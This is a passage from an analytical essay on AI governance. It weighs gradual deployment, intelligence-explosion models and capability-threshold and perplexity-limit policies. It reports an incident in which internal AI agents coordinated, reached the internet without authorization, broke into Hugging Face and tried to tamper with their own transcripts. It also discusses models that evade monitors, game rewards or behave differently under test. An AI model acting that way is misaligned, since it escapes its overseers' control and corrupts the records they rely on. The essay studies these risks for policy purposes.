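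They also doubted that a leading country could keep its advantage. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI, most of them in private companies, so secrets spread. In May 2025, they estimated that Chinese companies were at most six to twelve months behind American ones. A lead that short would matter little if the benefits take decades to arrive. On this reasoning, a government that launched a "Manhattan Project for AGI" would not know when it had finished and would gain little by finishing first.

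If this view is right, a company's announcement that it has built AGI gives a regulator nothing to act on. The regulator would still have to find out what the system can do, where people use it and what permissions they have given it, and it could have asked those questions before the announcement.

The argument from adoption is more convincing about jobs and growth than about deliberate harm. A hospital may need years to reorganise around an AI system, but a criminal can start using one to write phishing messages the same day. The essay also leaves out military AI, although the fear of a decisive advantage is largely about force, and a country can use a weapon without first spreading it through its whole economy.

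People may also give AI systems power faster than is wise. Zvi argues that once human supervisors only add delay, competition will push companies to remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without adequate oversight, and that regulation can strengthen those reasons. Both pressures exist, and which is stronger probably varies by industry. A crash is very expensive for an airline, but a software company may profit from moving first while its customers bear much of the cost of its mistakes.

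Narayanan and Kapoor were more tentative about self-improvement. They listed obstacles that automated research might not remove, such as the cost of computing power and the need for real-world data. But they accepted that they could be wrong and that AI systems that rapidly improved AI might have sudden effects even while ordinary adoption stayed slow. They therefore wanted early warning systems for self-improvement, which might come long before or after anything people agreed to call AGI. This concession allows for some institutions that prepare for rapid change, provided they watch for something more specific than AGI.

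### Resilience and continuing supervision

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) had already set out the two authors' wider position. It proposed resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risk, along with policies to reduce uncertainty about where AI is heading. Resilience means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whichever system causes it. The Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the measures into four groups. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, the second builds the technical and policy skills that later defences will need, the third helps whatever course AI takes, and the fourth makes sense only if AI remains under human control.

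They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which tries to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and consider it infeasible and probably counterproductive. For example, a bank that confirms large payments by telephone is better protected against a forged email no matter which model wrote it, whereas a rule that keeps criminals from using one model fails as soon as they get another.

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson examined Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026). They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They acknowledged that many readers, including Thompson, found their framework useful for economics but were unconvinced about safety, and stressed that they had made separate arguments for the two. They wrote that nonproliferation is brittle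 because it relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience distributes defences across society. They also warned that policymakers who do not invest heavily in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures that cost more and work less well. The success of a resilience policy therefore depends on governments paying for protection before they badly need it.

Distributed defences are attractive because several weak barriers can together stop more attacks than one strong barrier. A single barrier that stops 95 percent of attacks lets through 5 in 100. Four barriers that each stop only 60 percent let through $0.4^4$, or about 2.6 in 100, provided they fail independently. If one new capability defeats all four in the same way, the attacker gets through as often as if there were only one.

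A government that accepted this view would supervise AI continuously, without waiting for a special date for its powers to begin. It would require developers to report misuse, accidents and newly discovered abilities after release, much as drug companies report side effects. Many of its rules would depend on how a model is used, so the same model could face strict conditions in a hospital and very few in a video game. Such rules do little to stop people who intend to break them, so this approach also requires resilience.

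*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on large general-purpose models, recommended independent audits during a staged release and a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board would remove that pressure and could choose testers with a wider range of uses in mind. It would have a role in every significant release, without anyone having to decide whether the model was AGI.

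### When people can learn from release

Release can reveal failures that a laboratory would probably miss. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 uses, a thousand test runs have only about a 10 percent chance of showing it even once, but a million uses by the public will show it about a hundred times. Learning this way does little damage when the harm is a wrong answer about a train timetable, but when it is help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, finding out after release is too late.

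Developers also have to notice the failures. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full GPT-2's text, but the company thought a usable detector might need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. Suppose a detector that catches 95 percent of machine-written text also wrongly flags 5 percent of human writing. If machines wrote 100 out of 10,000 texts, it would flag 95 of those and 495 written by people. An investigator would struggle to find a propaganda campaign this way, so OpenAI's failure to find strong evidence of misuse in 2019 was only weak evidence that there was no misuse. The company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

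A developer can undo a release by switching off a model that it hosts, but it cannot recall parameters that other people have copied. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the parameters, but the parameters leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper also notes that serious research into social effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years. Zvi therefore favours much more caution with open releases than with closed ones, and thinks that iterative deployment makes sense only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

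Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that gradual release works best when developers release models often and change little each time. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so slightly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, objected that gradual rollouts could expose the public to harmful abilities before developers had fully dealt with them.

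OpenAI's 2025 statement partly answers these objections. The company says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed. These exceptions are sensible, but somebody has to decide before public release whether a model needs them, using tests and forecasts made without evidence from wider use. For the most dangerous abilities, learning from release therefore still depends on judgement in advance, and a developer that makes that judgement alone also decides how much risk everyone else will bear.

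## The view that the decisive jump is still ahead

Those who still expect a decisive jump point out that people did most of the research behind the language models released so far. They think this matters more than how gradually the models were released. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, they argue, each improvement will add to the research capacity available for the next, and advances that would have taken years could take months. On this view, the early planners may have misjudged the period before that point, but years of gradual releases do not show that they were wrong about what follows it.

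Some people who hold this view expect a jump in capability. Others think progress could stay on trend and still reach a point where a failure is too large to recover from. Both groups doubt that a company can prepare for a system that powerful by releasing weaker ones and correcting its mistakes.

### Whether lessons carry over to stronger systems

OpenAI had inferred that, because AI progress is continuous, each system prepares its makers for the next. The essay on MIRI's site, a March 2025 reply, disputes this. Its author suspected that OpenAI was using "continuous" to mean slow and gradual rather than on trend. They found OpenAI's forecast of enormous change within a few years reasonable, but thought such change would depend on new processes, such as AI improving itself, and could not come from extending existing trend lines.

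The essay's main complaint is that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence depends on an unproven idea. OpenAI does not know how to make a superintelligent system reliably do what people intend, so it hopes to build an AI that will help solve this alignment problem. But an AI capable of that work might also be capable of causing a catastrophe, and nobody knows which ability would come first or how far apart they would be. OpenAI admits that the idea is "not yet proven" and says that evidence from later systems could change its approach. The essay argues that a company should produce the proof before it builds something that might kill everyone.

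The author also points out that OpenAI was once more candid. In 2023, it said its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they relied on human supervision. Its 2025 statement nevertheless offered AI-written critiques as an example of a method that scales, citing a 2022 result in which they helped people notice flaws in AI-written summaries. The method may well help with the next few generations of models, but that is a much weaker claim than saying it scales to superintelligence.

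The essay is right that the burden of proof should be heavy when a mistake cannot be undone, but its evidence for the danger is weaker. It cites the extinction of many large animals over the last 50,000 years, around the time humans reached their regions, as evidence that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage. This supports a link between intelligence and power over long periods, but it is little evidence of how quickly an AI would gain such power or what it would do with it.

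Zvi's argument is narrower and easier to apply. He supports iterative deployment for now and does not expect AI to go instantly from useless to self-improving. But he thinks precautions that worked for one model can stop working for the next, even if capability has risen no faster than usual. This could happen when a process no longer needs a person. If nine steps out of ten are automatic, the process is still limited by the speed of the person doing the tenth. Automating that last step makes the system far more useful, but it also removes the person who might have noticed a problem.

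He also doubts that stacking safeguards helps as much as it seems to. A model that has learned to behave well only when tested may also be good at evading monitors and investigators. Zvi would count the four layers that OpenAI adds to its safety training as perhaps one extra chance to catch a failure. If safety training and the four added layers each stopped 60 percent of failures independently, about 1 percent would get through, but 16 percent would get through if the four added layers worked only as well as one.

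An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives this argument some support, though it does not show that capability had jumped. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the company had set roughly 1,200 internal agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Several precautions failed in the same episode, and rules that start at public release would not have applied because the agents were working inside the company.

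### The simplest model of automated research

Chan and 21 co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, give the modern version of Good's argument. They concentrate on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to design and manufacture. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

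A workforce of that size would probably speed up research at first. Whether the pace then keeps rising depends on a quantity called $r$, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (It is the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ in Google DeepMind's growth model.) Suppose the stock of chips is fixed and AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. To double efficiency again, they must raise cumulative effort by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, but there are twice as many of them to do it. If $T_n$ is the time the $n$th doubling takes, then

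$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

Each doubling is therefore faster than the last when $r$ is above 1 and slower when $r$ is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes four months.

| $r$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 19 months | 8 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 4 months | 3 years 4 months |
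| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6 weeks | 2 years 1 month |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The developer reaches that level in every row, but a government would have eight years to respond in one case and two in another. With $r$ at 1.2, efficiency would become infinite within another year, as on Bostrom's accelerating curve, unless a limit outside the model stopped it.

### Estimates of r

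Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that at such values, without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the ranges around the estimates extend below 1, and Ho and Whitfill call their measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect.

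In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that under steady growth, $r$ equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The published estimates they list for efficiency growth in leading models range from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because some cover only pretraining and others the whole development process. If research effort triples each year, which is in line with the growth they report in staff and chips, the lowest estimate gives an $r$ of 0.8 and the highest 2.1. The choice of estimate can therefore change the forecast from growth that fades to growth that runs away.

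Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, tried to account for this uncertainty in a forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They gave a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. Progress at these rates would be far slower than in Yudkowsky's week-long explosion, but it would still outpace most legislation.

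### Compute, experiments and time

The simple model assumes that more researchers means more research. But researchers have to run experiments, which use the same scarce chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

How much this matters depends on whether small experiments are informative. If researchers can learn what works in the largest models only by testing it at a fixed fraction of their size, the supply of chips limits the number of tests, and another million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data available would rule out a software-driven explosion in that case. But developers already predict some results from very small models, and better research might improve those predictions.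 Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

Training also takes time, with the longest runs now lasting three months or more. In the example with $r$ at 1.2, each doubling from the fourth onwards takes less than three months, so acceleration would stall there if each doubling needed a new three-month run. Developers might avoid this by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, though nobody knows how much improvement this can yield.

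Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute is the sum of what two processes use. If each uses half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. This "growth spurt" ends unless AI also starts to improve the other process. Davidson and three co-authors found in 2026 that automation could in principle overcome such bottlenecks if it advanced quickly enough in both software and hardware. However, Chan and colleagues note that there is little evidence about which tasks will remain hard.

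Because AI does not yet do all the research, $r$ alone cannot show whether an explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply it by the effect of better software on AI capability and the effect of greater capability on research effort. If the product exceeds 1, progress accelerates without any growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with an index that combines many tests of AI models, and calculate that acceleration requires each extra point to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain per point since coding agents appeared is 9 percent. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the fourfold increase required. They conclude that progress is not currently self-sustaining, but that the gain per point has been rising.

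This is the most useful evidence on either side because it gives people a number to track instead of an argument about what superintelligence would be like. It also suggests that the feedback Yudkowsky described in 2008 is real but, so far, too weak to run by itself.

### Rules for a short critical period

If the feedback becomes strong enough, the important events will happen inside a few companies, possibly before the public sees the models involved. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring independent tests before internal deployment, or placing auditors inside the companies. They compare these auditors to the inspectors that the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. They also want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their software is improving, so that outsiders could detect an explosion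 early.

Chan and colleagues also want powers to halt research. Data centre operators and governments could prepare ways to pause particular research workloads, and regulators could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Such a limit directly addresses the mismatch between smooth technical progress and the calendar. In the example above, a rule allowing one doubling every six months would hold back the developer from the start, and by the tenth doubling it would slow progress fourfold. A limit would also delay medical and other benefits, and a government could abuse the power by slowing every company except a favoured one. Since there would be no time to design these measures during the critical period, Chan and colleagues recommend emergency plans and war games beforehand.

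Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, think this kind of supervision is far from enough. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that engineers can learn from failures only while AI is too weak to kill them, and that their methods must then work on the first attempt with a system that is strong enough. They therefore call for an international ban on building more powerful AI. The necessary chips would be gathered in places that several countries can monitor, and force would be a last resort against anyone who builds outside the agreement. Their argument requires only that nobody can test the decisive safeguards in advance on AI strong enough to kill people, so it applies even without a sudden jump in capability.

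*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, describes something closer to the standby authority that Bostrom's argument suggested. In it, a leading American company uses its best systems to speed up its own research and keeps them from the public. After finding signs that the newest system is working against them, a small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to continue. The committee races on in one ending and slows down in the other. Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not recommend the slowdown as a plan, and even that ending leaves a handful of people with extraordinary power. Four of the five later co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), which Chan and colleagues cite among work on verifying international agreements to pace AI.

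In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought suggest that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and that losing control of AI is only one of the resulting problems. Governments might also have to deal with new weapons, a small group seizing power, claims to resources in space and the moral status of digital minds, all within a few years. A well-behaved superintelligence could help with some of these problems, but others would arrive before it did or depend on choices that are hard to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore argue that people should begin preparing now.

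These views call for different institutions. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an inspector inside a company may find a fatal problem that nobody knows how to fix, and only a halt would help. If the greater danger is a small group taking control, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear it might be, then a body set up to prevent this, with the power to stop everyone else's research, could itself take control. Courts, legislatures or rival states would have to be able to check it and act as quickly as it does.

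A government that cannot tell who is right can still build the ability to inspect and to pause without committing to a ban. Inspection would be useful even if $r$ is well below 1, since internal systems can do harm without an intelligence explosion. A standing halt is harder to justify on current evidence, because it depends much more on Yudkowsky and Soares being right that there would be no recovering from the first serious failure.

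### What would count against the view

Gradual progress can be evidence for or against a future jump, because researchers use data from those years to estimate $r$. If better records showed that efficiency had grown much more slowly than research effort, the case for an explosion would be weaker, even before anyone had automated the research. Critics can fairly object that looser versions of the theory always place the jump in the future, so no amount of gradual progress could refute them.

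The evidence against the view would be stronger if AI did nearly all the research at several companies and its effective workforce had grown 100-fold, but software efficiency was improving no faster than before. That would mean diminishing returns or bottlenecks were offsetting almost all of the added effort. The comparison would have to account for growth in computing power, since the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which would raise capability even if the software feedback were weak. It would also count against the view if the gain per capability point stayed near 9 percent or fell as models improved, or if experiments showed that useful tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

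An acceleration could also happen without being decisive. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the rest of the economy. AI might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers quickly, but much more slowly at work that depends on experience in the physical world. That would confirm the mechanism but undermine the claim that whoever controlled it would control everything else.

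Zvi's claim about precautions is easier to check. After each new model, a developer could record which of the previous model's safeguards still worked, and whether any that failed did so together. If safeguards held through several large increases in capability, or failed one at a time while others caught the problem, his worry would look exaggerated. *AI 2027* can also be tested, because its scenario reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, but missing that date would be stronger evidence against the timetable than against the mechanism.

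Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is the hardest to test, because they expect success with weak systems whether or not strong ones are fatal. A theory that explained how a model forms its goals, and correctly predicted the behaviour of successively stronger models, would be much stronger evidence against it than more years without a disaster.

Most of these tests depend on information that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of research spending goes to running AI systems that do the research, one of the figures needed to calculate whether the threshold is near.

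## The view that many capability thresholds should replace one

Nobody yet has the data to show whether AI research is about to accelerate uncontrollably, but companies still have to decide what to do with their next model. A third view would let them decide without settling that dispute. Its supporters, many of whom work at AI companies, accept that AI may improve gradually. But they think particular abilities become dangerous at particular levels, so a developer's obligations should begin at those levels instead of at AGI. For example, a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent needs strict safeguards even if it does accounting badly.

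### From a threat to a safeguard

Under a threshold policy, a developer starts from a threat, such as people with no scientific training making a biological weapon. It asks what stops them now and what help from an AI would remove that obstacle. Textbooks and journals already contain much of the theory, so the missing help may be practical troubleshooting, like the advice an experienced colleague gives when an experiment fails. The developer then sets the capability threshold at the level of help that would make a serious difference.

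Each threshold then needs a test. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions about laboratory methods, or a trial in which novices attempt a harmless procedure, some with the model and others with only a search engine. They should test the model at its strongest, without its training to refuse harmful requests and with access to useful software, because determined users will try to do the same.

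Because developers test only occasionally, they also set a warning level below the threshold. When a model reaches that level, the developer must finish preparing safeguards it specified in advance before it continues. These might include filters on conversations about pathogens and much tighter protection of the model's parameters, because a thief who copied the parameters could run the model without the filters. Some policies restrict only release at this point, while stricter ones also stop the developer from training anything more capable.

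Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave this arrangement its best-known defence in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay deployment or development if they are not ready. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree to such a commitment. A promise to take precautions if AI becomes able to help terrorists gives a plan to people who expect that ability next year, and people who doubt it will ever arrive lose little by agreeing. The commitment also doesn't restrict harmless models, and engineers can use it to work out which safeguards to start building.

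This works only if both people trust the test, because a sceptic who expects false alarms gives something up by signing. Karnofsky accepted that the early commitments were rough, and hoped companies would try them voluntarily so regulators could later adopt the ones that worked. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, which had published the first such policy a year earlier.

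OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) applied similar reasoning to regulation and asked for public oversight "commensurate with capabilities". Most developers and almost all uses of 2025-era AI would face few new rules. If superintelligence arrived too quickly for ordinary regulation to handle, OpenAI expected to work closely with the governments of several countries.

### The first policies and the Seoul commitments

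Three companies published policies of this kind within eight months. They scheduled their tests by "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (December 2023) | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Catastrophic misuse; early signs of autonomy | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI research |
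| Levels | AI Safety Levels, which apply to the whole model | Low, medium, high or critical in each category | One or more "Critical Capability Levels" in each domain |
| Growth in effective compute between tests | 4-fold | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay deployment | Do not deploy above medium; do not develop further above high | Hold deployment or development, or add other protections |

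Anthropic modeled its levels on the biosafety levels of American laboratories. A model reached the third level if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic had not yet defined the fourth level, but promised to do so before it trained models at the third. This approach suits gradual progress, because the company could use what it learned at one level to write the rules for the next, but it would be little use if a model skipped a level.

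OpenAI defined all four of its levels at once. A model would be rated critical in cybersecurity, for example, if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. But the limits on deployment and further development applied to a model's score after OpenAI added safeguards. A model with high dangerous ability could therefore count as medium if the company believed its safeguards worked, and a mistake about them could lead it to deploy a model that the limit was meant to stop.

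DeepMind defined one of its levels as a model's ability to acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. It also separated protection against theft from restrictions on use. For instance, a model that speeds up AI research may need strong protection against theft even if no customer ever has access to it.

In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to identify the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The voluntary commitments spread this kind of policy widely, but each company chose its own thresholds, so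 the same ability could cross one signatory's threshold and not another's.

### How much margin a test needs

A warning level gives a developer time only if the developer tests often enough. Anthropic's first policy set the warning level so that a model's effective compute could grow sixfold beyond it before Anthropic expected the model to become dangerous. In the worst case, a model narrowly misses the warning level at one test and grows fourfold by the next. It is then at 67 percent of the dangerous level and can grow only another 1.5-fold before reaching it.

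More generally, let $M$ be the margin, $k$ the growth between tests and $g$ the growth in effective compute per year. The time left after the warning, in years, is at worst

$$t = \frac{\ln (M/k)}{\ln g}$$

The table assumes a margin of six and tenfold growth a year.

| Growth between tests | Worst position when the warning comes | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 33% of the dangerous level | 5.7 months |
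| 4-fold | 67% | 2.1 months |
| 6-fold | 100% | none |
| 8-fold | 133% | already past it |

The developer can always gain time by stopping, and the last column shows how long it can wait before doing so. If growth speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the 2.1 months shrink to about one. A trial with human novices could easily take longer than a month, so a developer that expects rapid growth needs wider margins as well as more frequent tests.

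The calculation also assumes that ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute, which Google DeepMind calls approximate continuity. Suppose a test has a warning level of 20 percent and a dangerous level of 60 percent. If a model scores 10 percent, then 15, then 70, it passes both levels between two tests, and the developer gets no early warning. GPT-3's jump on arithmetic word problems spanned more than a tenfold increase in training computation, so a developer testing at every fourfold increase would have tested at least once in between, but might have seen nothing unusual.

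New post-training methods can also raise a model's abilities with little extra computing power, so Anthropic and DeepMind planned further tests every three months. These tests help detect steady improvement after training, but no schedule can guarantee a warning if a single change takes a model past both levels.

### Pachocki and OpenAI propose a shared measure

Lists of dangerous abilities have gaps, because their authors can include only the threats they have thought of. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on 22 November that developers also share a general measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A program divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next. Over $N$ tokens, the log-perplexity, also called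 the loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Perplexity is $e^L$, and lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI measures it on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and more recently to about 0.76, when models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

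Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between about 0.70 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be, and says developers may not be testing for them. He therefore wants companies to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the essay does not settle what the milestone would be, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

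Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made this company policy on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed a series of capability thresholds, each of which developers would pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first would concern monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI wanted every leading company to accept the same standards so that a cautious company would not lose its competitive position, as OpenAI said it had by pausing in September.

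### Whether this brings back a single yardstick

Altman and Brockman describe perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ". This seems to return to the question of how intelligent a system is overall, which thresholds were meant to avoid. Unlike waiting for AGI, their proposal sets several limits, uses other evaluations and never gives one project special powers. But a developer still cannot tell from a general score which safeguard to build. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity values.

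The measure can rank systems badly, as it does with OpenAI's own models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared these models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives his figures.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
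| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. This is because perplexity measures only pretraining, and OpenAI gave o1 and o3 their advantage afterwards, by using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness and, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, names three others: companies use different data, the score does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach. As models approach that floor, smaller improvements in the score will mean larger gains in ability, so a margin of the same size will give less protection.

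Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. For example, a cap on pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase its score instead of doing what people want. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's recent models with larger pretraining scored lower on the company's automated measure of misbehaviour, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan warned that models' growing awareness of tests complicates this evidence. He would combine tests of finished models with direct tests of whether they can evade monitors, a measure of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. He would also delay using a new frontier model to build its successor.

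Loss is also hard to compare across companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, one that divides it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that divides it into 125 has a loss of 0.8. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) makes this point about Anthropic, whose models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but companies would still need a shared text that none of them had trained on.

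Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could provide one fairly easily. They worry more about cheating. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle to tell whether a company had chosen an unusual training objective honestly. Larsen and his co-authors also expect companies to keep discovering better algorithms that the limit prevents them from using. If somebody then lifted or broke the limit, capability could catch up very quickly, and the limit would have helped to produce the kind of jump that makes warning levels fail. The three still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, because even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare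 and the industry could tighten the standard later.

The measure has one advantage over tests of dangerous abilities. Developers can forecast loss before a training run and watch it fall during the run, so they are less likely to overshoot a limit by accident. They may still have little time. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell from around 0.9 to 0.76 in roughly a year. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months, and a warning level at 0.73 would give about eleven weeks' notice.

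The first threshold policies used a general measure, effective compute, to decide when to test models. Perplexity seems well suited to this too. A large fall in perplexity could trigger a search for new abilities, including ones nobody had listed, while specific tests would determine which safeguards the model needed. A hard limit would rely much more heavily on perplexity, which ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

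### What tests can establish

Testers may get a reassuring result only because they missed a better prompt or tried too few times. If 30 novices attempt a procedure with a model's help and all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10 percent, since at that rate all 30 would fail about 5 percent of the time. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase and the main current auditing methods to get worse, so tests could become less reliable just as developers need them more.

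A high score is also hard to interpret. A model that beats virologists in a written exam may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Models can therefore pass the simpler tests long before anyone knows whether a realistic trial would show a serious danger. Anthropic was in this position in 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger.

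A developer should require stronger evidence for more disruptive safeguards. A filter on a narrow range of biological questions inconveniences few people, so suspicion is enough to justify it. Halting all training is far more disruptive, and a company that did so after every ambiguous test would soon look for reasons to change the test. Policies are more likely to last if they attach less disruptive safeguards to the warning level and more disruptive ones to stronger evidence, provided the dangerous ability does not arrive before that evidence.

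### Who sets the levels

In all three original policies, the company that hoped to profit from a model also decided what level of capability counted as dangerous, ran or commissioned the tests, and could rewrite the policy. Anthropic required its board to approve changes, and OpenAI's board could reverse management's decisions, but both boards were part of the companies. In 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked dangers. Companies ought to revise policies they wrote before anyone knew which tests would work, but outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a concession to commercial pressure, especially if the change comes as a model approaches the old threshold.

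A shared standard would make it harder for one company to weaken its own rules unnoticed, but the companies could still all agree on a level comfortable for them. The September and November essays by Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called for governments to help set the pace, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation to do so. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the thresholds, and the law would block the training or deployment of models that passed them without matching improvements in safety. Amodei did not propose threshold values, so the agency would have to choose them, and it would depend on the companies for access to the models and for much of the expertise needed to test them.

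## Whether the theory produced the institutions

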